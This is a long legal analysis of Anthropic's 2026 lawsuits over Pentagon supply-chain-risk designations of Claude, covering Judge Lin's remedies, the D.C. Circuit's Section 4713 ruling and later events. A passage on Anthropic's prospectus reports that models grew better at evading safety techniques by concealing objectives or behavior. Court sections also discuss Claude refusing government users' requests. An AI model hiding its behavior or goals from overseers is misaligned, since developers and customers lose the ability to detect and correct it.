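Anthropic lost completely on only one claim, that Trump had no power to issue the presidential directive. The claim relied on *Youngstown*, a Supreme Court case from the Korean War. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. Anthropic argued that Trump's order to stop using its technology also rested on neither.

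Lin thought Anthropic had barely argued the point. The company mentioned four statutes that regulate when agencies may exclude suppliers from federal contracting, but only as examples, and was not suing under any of them. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his powers under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had also clearly exceeded any "background constitutional authority" he might have. Its brief reference to Congress's control over federal spending was not enough to show this.

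The government had the easier side of this argument because the president supervises the executive branch. Few people would see a constitutional problem if he told agencies to switch to a cheaper word processor. Lin held only that Anthropic had failed to prove Trump lacked the power to issue this directive, not that he had it. A company that sued under a particular procurement statute, or made a fuller constitutional argument, might do better.

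Lin still found the directive unlawful under the First Amendment because it punished speech. That claim did not require Anthropic to show that Trump lacked the power to choose the agencies' software.

The government also objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the president. Lin replied that Trump was not a defendant and that Anthropic wanted to stop the agencies from carrying out his directive. She again cited *Youngstown*, in which the injunction bound the commerce secretary, not Truman. Trump does not have to withdraw his post, but the agencies covered by the injunction may not act on it.

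### The order on relief

Lin set out the remedies in a separate order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes its terms and reports that the court closed the case on 27 August, so she appears to have issued it on the day of the ruling. The order:

- declares that the government's actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act;
- forbids the government to implement, enforce or give effect to the directives;
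- cancels the Section 3252 designation and sends it back to the Pentagon;
- cancels Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and the steps other agencies took to implement Trump's directive.

The declaration settles who was right and binds both sides if the same dispute comes up again. Anthropic can also show it to customers worried about the label. But the declaration contains no order to do anything, so an official who ignored it would not be in contempt of court.

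Vacatur cancels the legal force of an agency's action. It also helps companies that took no part in the lawsuit, since a military contractor no longer has to wonder whether Hegseth's ban applies to it. But Lin could not vacate Trump's post, because vacatur works only on agency actions and the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Vacatur also does not stop an agency from taking the same action again.

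The permanent injunction bars the defendants from certain future actions, and a court can punish them if they disobey it. Unlike the March injunction, it stays in force after the case ends, although a higher court could still overturn it.

Lin did not need to cancel all of Hegseth's post. She called it a "close call" whether his instruction to designate Anthropic was itself a final agency action or only the start of the formal process, and she left the question open because the designation was unlawful either way.

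### The request to keep the designation in force

The government asked Lin to send the designation and the Hegseth directive back to the Pentagon without cancelling them, which would have kept them in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes. Courts in the western states sometimes allow this, depending on how serious the mistakes are and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Lin cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit left an environmental decision in place because cancelling it could have led to regional blackouts and been "economically disastrous."

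The government could also cite *Hesai* and the two older terrorism cases, in which the appeals court in Washington had left the designations in force. Lin distinguished those cases because their errors were only procedural, and the government could fix them by disclosing its evidence and considering the response. More procedure would not fix the problems here, because she had found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority for his ban on contractors.

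On disruption, Lin noted that her injunction had blocked both measures for more than five months and that the government had not shown any resulting harm. This is limited evidence, because the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under Section 4713 throughout that time, so nobody had seen what would happen if it could use neither Section 4713 nor Section 3252. But the government could not easily make this argument, because it would have meant admitting that the Pentagon could manage without the Section 3252 designation.

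### The test for a permanent injunction

To get an injunction, Anthropic had to meet a four-part test that the Supreme Court set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. It had to show that it had suffered an irreparable injury, that money or other ordinary legal remedies could not make up for that injury, that the balance of hardship between the two sides justified an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

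Lin found irreparable injury in the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights and in the growing deterrent effect on other speakers. She also accepted the company's estimate that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures took effect again. The government answered that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that no agency had yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin thought this showed only that the March injunction was working, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would remain safe without it.

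A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by voluntarily stopping the conduct, but only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct is unlikely to happen again. The government was still defending its actions in court and had refused to agree to an order against them. For the same reasons, Lin found that ordinary legal remedies would be inadequate.

As in March, she considered hardship and the public interest together. She saw no evidence that the measures would prevent any specific danger to national security, and the government could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Leaving the measures in place would prolong the constitutional violations and discourage other people from speaking, which would harm the public too.

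The government's last objection was that Anthropic did not need both vacatur and an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court said that a court should not add an injunction if the "less drastic remedy" of vacatur is enough. Lin doubted that this remark was binding and did not decide whether it applied to a case that combined constitutional and statutory claims. Assuming that it did, she found vacatur insufficient because it could not apply to Trump's directive or prevent further retaliation. That reasoning is strongest for the civilian agencies. Vacatur had already cancelled the Section 3252 designation, so there the injunction mainly serves to prevent another one.

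### No seven-day delay

The government asked Lin to delay the permanent injunction for seven days. Such a delay, called an administrative stay, gives the losing side time to ask a higher court for a longer one. Lin had allowed seven days in March, but this time she refused. The government had been complying with the earlier injunction for more than five months, which gave it "ample opportunity" to identify any harm, and it had not shown irreparable harm.

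The refusal probably changed little at first for the agencies, which were already under much the same restrictions. But it meant they could not start carrying out Trump's directive again between the two injunctions.

### What the government may still do

Lin said it was undisputed that the Pentagon may choose another AI supplier, and she did not order any agency to buy Claude, keep using it or renew a contract. The ruling also did not require the Pentagon to stop its move from Anthropic to competitors. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that this move was about two-thirds complete and that the Pentagon was deploying OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks.

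Agencies may also end existing contracts with Anthropic if they follow the terms of those contracts and the ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon may still insist on the any-lawful-use clause. Lin did not find the clause unlawful or give Anthropic a right to sell Claude with its usage limits attached. If Anthropic refuses the clause again, the Pentagon can turn down its offer.

A lawful decision to drop Claude will sometimes be hard to tell from an unlawful one. In February and March, agencies announced that they were following Trump's order. If an agency instead quietly let a contract lapse and said that a competitor's model was cheaper, Anthropic would have much less evidence. The company would have to show that the agency was carrying out the directive or retaliating again, and agencies normally have wide discretion over what they buy.

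Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation and sent it back to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon may also reconsider it. To designate Anthropic again, it would need, on her reading of the law, some fact suggesting that Anthropic might covertly sabotage a system. It would also have to avoid the procedural errors she found and, except in an emergency, hear from Anthropic first.

The Pentagon's Section 4713 designation remained in force because it was outside Judge Lin's power. Her ruling therefore mattered most for Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and for military contractors' work for other customers.

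## How the government and Anthropic responded, late August to December 2026

Lin issued her ruling on the evening of Thursday 27 August. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was glad of the ruling that "this supply chain risk designation was unlawful" and wanted to work "productively with the government" on AI for national security, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. A separate designation under Section 4713 was still in force.

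The White House did not immediately respond to NPR, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The Justice Department did not immediately answer questions about the decision or a possible appeal, FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported. Jason Oxman, who heads ITI, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic in court, said the ruling upheld "the rule of law in U.S. public procurement."

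On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appeared on stage with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina. Afterwards he told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together." When Axios asked whether he trusted Amodei, he said yes and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

He was probably referring to a separate dispute. In June the administration had used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared users could get around their safeguards. The two sides agreed on guardrails within a few weeks, and the administration lifted the restrictions. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also been giving Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House, after personality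 clashes between Amodei and officials.

Lutnick's own department was one of the agencies that had just lost to Anthropic on its constitutional claims.

### Michael's statement of 3 September

Emil Michael contradicted Lutnick's message the next day. He wrote on X that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base" (the companies that supply the military).

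Michael was right about the Pentagon, because Lin had canceled only the Section 3252 designation and the appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other one. But he did not mention Lin's ruling from a week earlier, and his spokespeople did not answer when FedScoop asked what he meant.

Michael's post was only partly true about the defense industry. Under Section 4713, the Pentagon could still bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but not in their work for other customers, because Lin had canceled Hegseth's wider ban. Michael presumably knew the difference, since he had said in March that Boeing was free to build commercial jets with Anthropic's help. A supplier who read only his post could easily have concluded that the whole ban had survived.

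Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the government would also have to explain how it could enforce the remaining designation without violating the injunction (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Lin had forbidden the government to carry out Hegseth's directive, which had ordered his department to designate Anthropic.

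The government had a fairly good answer, because Congress gave the appeals court in Washington the job of reviewing Section 4713 designations. Lin could not cancel this one directly, and her injunction probably could not have done so indirectly. Anthropic did not rely on the injunction there. It told the appeals court that Lin's reasoning was "persuasive authority," which judges may follow but need not. Government lawyers filed their disagreement on the day of Michael's post.

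Michael gave a fuller account at a defense industry conference the following week. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic had been designated "under two different laws" and that the Washington case was "the more important one." He called the Washington court a higher court and "more of a national security-oriented forum," and accused Anthropic of forum shopping, or choosing a court it expected to be sympathetic, when it sued in San Francisco.

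The Washington case did matter more to the Pentagon, though not to civilian agencies. The appeals court there is higher than Lin's court but does not hear appeals from it, so it could not overturn her ruling. The charge of forum shopping is also weak, because Anthropic is based in San Francisco and had to bring its Section 4713 case in Washington. Michael may have been thinking of who appointed the judges. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed two of the three judges in the Washington case.

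Lutnick made his remark the day before government lawyers were back in court defending the designation, and he did not limit it to exports. He may have been satisfied with the safeguards on Anthropic's exports while Michael still worried about weapons systems. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that what the two men said seemed contradictory "because it is." Grossi warned that the confusion could hurt Anthropic, because other companies might avoid doing business with it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target."

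### The Ninth Circuit appeal

Axios and NPR both expected the government to appeal against the August ruling. It is unclear whether it did.

The government has an older appeal before the Ninth Circuit. Justice Department lawyers filed notice of it on 2 April, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), but it concerned Lin's temporary injunction of March. In October the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrote that "the Ninth Circuit case remains ongoing," without mentioning a new appeal. It probably meant the April appeal, which the Ninth Circuit had put on hold until the Washington case was over. That case was still open in November because Anthropic had asked for a rehearing.

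The April appeal would probably not be enough to overturn the August ruling. Courts normally treat an appeal against a temporary injunction as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide, once a permanent injunction replaces it. The government would need to file a new notice of appeal, for which federal rules allow 60 days after a civil judgment. If Lin's court entered judgment on 27 August, when it closed the case, the period ended on 26 October. A judge can extend the deadline, and certain motions postpone it.

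There is also no sign that a higher court suspended the ruling. The Clearinghouse lists no request for a stay after the one Lin refused, so her order appears to have remained in force.

The government had less reason to hurry after 25 September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon could then exclude Claude from its own work without winning in California. A new appeal would mainly have aimed to restore the ban at civilian agencies and remove the finding that Trump and Hegseth had punished a critic. The government might still have wanted both. If it did let the deadline pass, it gave up the ordinary chance to reverse that finding, and the permanent injunction will stay in place unless a court later changes it.

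### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon kept removing Claude throughout the litigation. Davies's deadline was 29 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported that Michael was talking about the military's classified systems. In June Michael had put the figure at about two-thirds.

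The hardest part of the move away from Claude, replacing it in the Maven Smart System, was already over. Maven is the Palantir software that American forces use to analyze intelligence and identify targets, and Claude had been one of the models behind it. Michael said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago," so the move must have happened well before Lin's August ruling.

By 5 October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products," including in Maven. If so, it finished roughly on time. It is unclear whether the statement covered every part of the department, because Davies could grant exemptions for critical work, and the press had reported in the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos.

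Michael described the change as an improvement. He said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He offered no test results, and he had reason to praise the replacements because he had led the break with Anthropic.

But an official who spoke anonymously to Vincent at the same conference said Claude, which the official pays for at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, rather than the other companies' models. Users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email on that platform, so Claude might have been just as frustrating there.

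Michael also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," since any developer might fall behind its competitors. He now wanted several suppliers, but the designation kept Anthropic from being one of them.

The removal reduced what Anthropic could gain from winning in Washington. If the full appeals court canceled the Section 4713 designation, Anthropic could compete for Pentagon work again and contractors could put Claude back into military products. But the Pentagon would not have to reinstall Claude, and by then its staff would have spent months learning to use other models.

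### Claude at civilian agencies

Some civilian agencies were buying or seeking Claude well before the August ruling. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July through Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to the government, according to federal contract records reported by FedScoop. The commission evidently no longer felt bound by the order Trump had posted, even though it was not among the 17 agencies covered by Lin's March injunction and no court had forbidden it to follow that order.

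The Energy Department is a more striking example because it had complied with the ban in March, when its nuclear security administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The department's top technology official later told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude and that the department had first bought it in 2024. His remark described demand and does not establish that the nuclear weapons programs had resumed using Claude.

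The best evidence about most of the other agencies comes from July, when Anthropic's lawyer told Lin that most were still working with the company and two had paused their contracts. This doesn't show what happened at Treasury and the State Department, which had acted quickly in March. An agency that had already paid to switch to another model might not have wanted to switch back.

### The fate of the $200 million agreement

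The Pentagon threatened in February to cancel its two-year agreement with Anthropic, the most disputed of the company's federal contracts. It had probably not done so by the summer, when the government's lawyers argued to Lin that no agency had yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Some later accounts of the dispute treat the agreement as terminated, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

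The Pentagon may have ended the agreement since then, but it has not publicly confirmed doing so. If nobody ended it early, the agreement will run until about July 2027, though it may have little practical effect. The $200 million was a maximum, so the Pentagon could stop ordering work without formally canceling the agreement. The Pentagon also has little use for an agreement to build prototypes with Claude, because it has removed Claude from its systems.

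For Anthropic, the difference is mostly legal. A supplier can often claim some of its costs if the government terminates its contract, but usually not if the government just places no new orders.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the dispute again for potential investors in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before first selling stock to the public. The prospectus came out on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

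In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. It said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported similar warnings about lost revenue and disruption to the business on 2 October. Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

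These warnings fit what Anthropic had told both courts about the harm to its business, but they add little independent support. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they omit. Anthropic also described what might happen and gave no figure for business it had already lost.

Other passages in the prospectus bear on the government's case, although they are not about the Pentagon. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." It also wrote that Claude does a growing share of its coding and research, and that if Claude misbehaved in that work, it could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models."

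These warnings lend some support to the government's argument that a dangerous behavior might get past the Pentagon's tests, because a model that can hide its behavior from its own developer might also hide it from a customer. But the prospectus describes accidents that Anthropic is trying to prevent and contains no evidence that the company would sabotage a model.

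## The September 2026 appeals decision that upheld a second designation

On 25 September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The government won without evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage, because the majority read Section 4713 as covering a supplier that openly builds restrictions into its product, whatever its reasons. The judges could therefore believe most of what Anthropic said about itself and still rule against it.

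### What Section 4713 allows

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency keep information technology that poses a national security risk out of that agency's purchases. The agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and can forbid its other contractors to use that supplier for work on agency contracts. Hegseth could apply this designation to everything the Pentagon buys because the power is not confined to national security systems. It does not extend to other agencies' purchases or to a contractor's private business.

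Section 4713 defines supply chain risk much as Section 3252 does, but its definition is broader in two places. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "extract data" from it, maliciously give it an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The interference may come at any stage from design to retirement, but its effect must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works or the information it holds.

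As under Section 3252, the agency head must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head must also specify which kinds of purchasing action the agency may take. Unlike Section 3252, this law requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the decision.

If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice. He must give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency.

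Hegseth used this exception on 3 March. Anthropic received a short notice by email the next day, but the determination itself did not arrive until 19 March, according to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026). The Pentagon sent its supporting documents the same day, two days after filing the Michael memorandum with Lin's court. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

Anthropic then filed a second petition, apparently to challenge that refusal. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the judges combined the two petitions on 24 June and took further briefs until August. Unlike Lin, they therefore had a decision that Hegseth had made after Anthropic answered his evidence.

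### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

Katsas had to decide whether a company can "manipulate" its own product by designing it, and he thought it could. He reasoned that Anthropic is a "person" and that it affects Claude's design and operation by training the model to decline certain tasks. When Claude declines a task, the user loses a function, so in his view Anthropic has "denied" the user that function.

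According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The wording gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. A company can "extract data" from a customer openly or even by accident. The reading also makes practical sense, because a soldier whose software will not work is in the same danger whether the developer acted from principle or spite.

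However, it makes the definition extremely broad. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and makers of ordinary software also disable functions they don't want customers to use. If all of them "manipulate" their products, the definition covers almost everyone. The main remaining limits on the power are that the agency head must find that an exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, but judges are reluctant to second-guess such findings when national security is involved.

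### The evidence that persuaded the majority

Katsas drew much of his evidence from Anthropic. The company had told the court that it trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model to follow a constitution, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described as "a set of normative principles" that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality."

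Anthropic says these methods make Claude safer. The majority thought they also allowed a supplier's values to enter a military product. Michael had made much the same point in March when he worried about Claude's "policy bias."

The majority also relied on Claude's past behavior. Anthropic's restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended."

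Michael had written that this episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. But Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic itself had put into the record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Maduro. Those reports were secondhand, and Anthropic had denied them elsewhere, but they gave the judges more evidence than the single unexplained question Lin had considered.

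Anthropic repeated that it had no backdoor or "kill switch." Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." He had raised this argument at the May hearing. The Pentagon could keep its existing copy of Claude indefinitely, but it would soon be out of date.

This evidence shows that Anthropic can restrict Claude and sometimes does, but not that Claude Gov ever refused a lawful military task because of the contractual usage limits. The Pentagon presumably doesn't object to a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon. The majority had to infer that a company able to train its values into a model might also train in its contract terms. Lin had called a similar inference a leap, but she was looking for a sign of covert sabotage. On Katsas's reading, Anthropic could create the risk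 even by adding the restriction openly.

The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth had preferred "making a clean break" to investigating every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The judges thought such an investigation would be slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a good reason to reject case-by-case reviews, but a weaker reason to reject the alternatives of limiting the exclusion to weapons and intelligence systems or testing each new version of Claude more thoroughly before the Pentagon installed it.

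### Notice after the decision

Anthropic argued that there had been no emergency, so the Pentagon should have given it notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion. The majority held that any failure to do so was harmless. Anthropic had received the evidence on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth had rejected its response. The company had "already mounted a failed challenge," so it could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped.

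This reasoning has a weakness, because Hegseth may have been less open to persuasion by June than an official who had not yet decided. He had publicly called his decision final in February, and by June his department was defending it in two courts. But the majority could rely on an actual refusal, since Hegseth had Anthropic's explanation by June and still kept the designation. Lin could only guess what he would have done if he had understood how Claude worked.

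The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided on 18 August. In that case, the judges required a "particularized" reason for skipping advance notice and refused to assume that hearing from the company was pointless. The day after *Hesai* came out, Anthropic sent the Washington judges a new decision, presumably *Hesai*, and the government replied a week later.

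A panel of three judges cannot overrule an earlier panel of the same court, so Katsas and Rao had to decide Anthropic's case consistently with *Hesai*. The two decisions are easiest to reconcile through the remedy. In *Hesai*, the court left the listing in force and ordered only the missing procedure. Anthropic had already been through that procedure by June, so sending its case back would have achieved little.

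They are harder to reconcile on urgency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude while it was using the model in a war. It could argue that it needed to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems while it removed the model from existing ones. But contractors would not have added Claude to many more systems if the Pentagon had waited a week or two for Anthropic to reply.

### Speech or a refused contract term

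The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential," not for supporting more government regulation of AI.

Michael Dorf had warned in March that a court might make this distinction between what Anthropic refused to do and what it said. The government had long tolerated Anthropic's advocacy, which supports the distinction to some extent.

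Anthropic's strongest speech claim, however, concerned its public criticism of the Pentagon's demands rather than regulation. Lin had found that the government punished the company for that criticism. In his memorandum, Michael had included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for the designation. A court can reasonably conclude that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic anyway, but it has to explain why Michael mentioned the company's dealings with the press.

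### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same list of verbs and reached the opposite conclusion. Courts often interpret a general word by the specific words around it. Here "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she thought it should cover similar acts. In her view, Congress intended "manipulate" to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts by a supplier.

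She concluded that Anthropic's conduct fell outside that meaning because the company had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, and that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition, which is probably a mistake.

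She also said that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth the terms he wanted or "risk being designated a national security threat." The power to designate a supplier gives the government more leverage than an ordinary customer has, because it can keep the supplier out of other companies' contracts as well as threaten to buy elsewhere.

Her reading has the advantage of treating Section 4713 as a law about security threats, as its title suggests, rather than a general power over difficult suppliers. It explains less well why Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" when the older law already used "adversary" and "subvert". She could answer that "any person" covers more possible saboteurs without changing what counts as sabotage. For example, an employee or a criminal gang might tamper with a product without being an adversary of the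 United States.

The dissent also leaves the Pentagon with a practical problem. If an honest supplier's restrictions make its product unsuitable, the Pentagon still needs a way to keep that product out of other contractors' systems. It could write that exclusion into its contracts, but that would take longer than issuing a single designation.

### The two rulings compared

The appeals court was not reviewing Lin's ruling, and it said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The table compares her ruling with the majority opinion.

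| Point | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, limited to national security systems | Section 4713, covering information technology across the Pentagon |
| Record | Mainly the Pentagon's documents from before and during early March | Also Anthropic's response and Hegseth's refusal in June to reconsider |
| Key terms | An "adversary" may "subvert" a system, which means covert acts | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product, even openly and with good intentions |
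| Deference | Even the greatest deference requires some fact that points to sabotage | Balancing the risks of new technology is the secretary's responsibility |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had notice first, as in *Hesai* | The need for speed justified later notice, and any procedural error was harmless |
| Motive | The government punished public criticism, and its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

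Lin and Katsas differed over key terms mostly because they applied different laws. A court could agree with Lin that Anthropic was not going to subvert anything and also agree with Katsas that the company manipulates Claude's design. The different laws also explain much of the judges' apparent disagreement about deference. The law Lin applied required a fact that suggested secret sabotage, and the government had none. Under the law Katsas applied, it was enough that Anthropic had itself supplied a fact suggesting it might restrict what Claude does.

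Part of the difference over notice also comes from the laws, because Congress wrote an emergency exception into Section 4713. But an act of Congress cannot reduce what the Constitution requires, and both courts had to decide whether the same few days in March were too urgent for the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic first. The majority thought they were, but Lin disagreed.

Lin and the majority also interpreted the same incidents differently. Lin saw Claude's refusals of requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a fault in a commercial product that Anthropic was helping to fix. The majority counted refusals of government users' requests as proof that Anthropic's restrictions can interfere with the government's work. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither court had evidence of a comparable failure in Claude Gov.

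Lin and Katsas differed more sharply over the question about the overseas operation. Lin saw a single question whose content was unknown, followed by Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas called it a dispute about what the contract allowed. The press reports in the Washington record explain only part of the difference, because Amodei's assurance is still relevant to whether the Pentagon had reason to remain uncertain.

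Lin and the majority disagree most clearly about motive, because the First Amendment is the same under both statutes and the Michael memorandum was central to both cases. Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, which were much harder to explain as purchasing decisions. A judge could find those two measures retaliatory and still accept that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its own supply chain over the contract. But Lin found that the formal designation was retaliatory too, and she and the majority cannot easily both be right about that.

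### A contractor with two businesses

Suppose a company sells the Army software that schedules truck repairs. Claude is built into the software, and the company's programmers also use Claude Code to write it. The company also makes engines for fishing boats, and a chatbot that runs on Claude answers questions from the engine customers.

Hegseth's directive, as written, required the company to give up all of this or stop working for the military. It forbade the boat customers' chatbot as well as the Army software, because the chatbot was "commercial activity with Anthropic." The company's lawyers might have doubted that Hegseth had the power to order this, but until the government agreed in late March that he did not, keeping the chatbot meant risking the Army contract.

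After the August ruling, the company could keep the chatbot without that worry, because Lin had canceled the ban and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The ruling made no difference for the Army software. The Section 3252 designation she canceled might never have covered that software, since scheduling truck repairs is probably routine logistics and not part of a national security system.

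Section 4713 did cover the Army software, and Lin had no authority over that designation. The company therefore had to remove Claude from the product, stop using Claude Code to write it, and certify by Davies's deadline of 29 September that it had done both.

The September decision left the company in the same legal position as before, but it ended the chance that the appeals court would cancel the designation before the deadline four days later. The company could still use the chatbot, and it could still use Claude in software for a civilian agency unless that agency had its own lawful rule against doing so.

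Keeping the two businesses apart is difficult. If a programmer uses Claude Code to write a login page for the boat business and a colleague copies it into the Army product, the company's certificate may be false. The company could keep separate tools and code for each business, but many companies would find it cheaper to use one AI system for everything. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Hegseth had no power to order contractors to do so.

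### Critics and defenders of the decision

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, was one of the four associations that had filed a brief for Anthropic. It objected to the decision within hours (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). A week later, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it called the result "troubling" and said the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain where they stand.

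Its complaint about uncertainty is fair, though. Even a contractor that never sabotages its products has to choose what they will and will not do, and the majority's definition leaves unclear which of those choices the Pentagon might later treat as a risk.

Companies may also become more careful about taking a dispute with the Pentagon to the press, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested. A company in a contract dispute cannot know in advance whether officials will hold its refusal or its interviews against it, and it loses little by keeping quiet. In principle, companies should not need this caution, because the majority held that the Pentagon had not acted on Anthropic's speech.

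The main concern of the decision's defenders is that soldiers, rather than Anthropic, would suffer if Claude refused a task in combat. They therefore think the Pentagon should be free to act on a reasonable doubt about a supplier without first proving that it means harm. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the ruling as confirmation that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

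Almost nobody disputes that the Pentagon may refuse to rely on Anthropic, and Lin said the same. The defenders must also show that the Pentagon needs to be able to keep Claude out of what other companies sell it. They have a real argument, because canceling one contract with Anthropic would not do that. Whether this justifies calling the company a security risk depends on how well ordinary contract terms could have kept Claude out, and the majority gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt on that question.

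The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit listed fifteen briefs from outside groups supporting Anthropic, including ones from former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and 149 former judges. Only one outsider, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the government. The briefs show that many people with military experience disagreed with Hegseth about what security required.

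### The petition for rehearing

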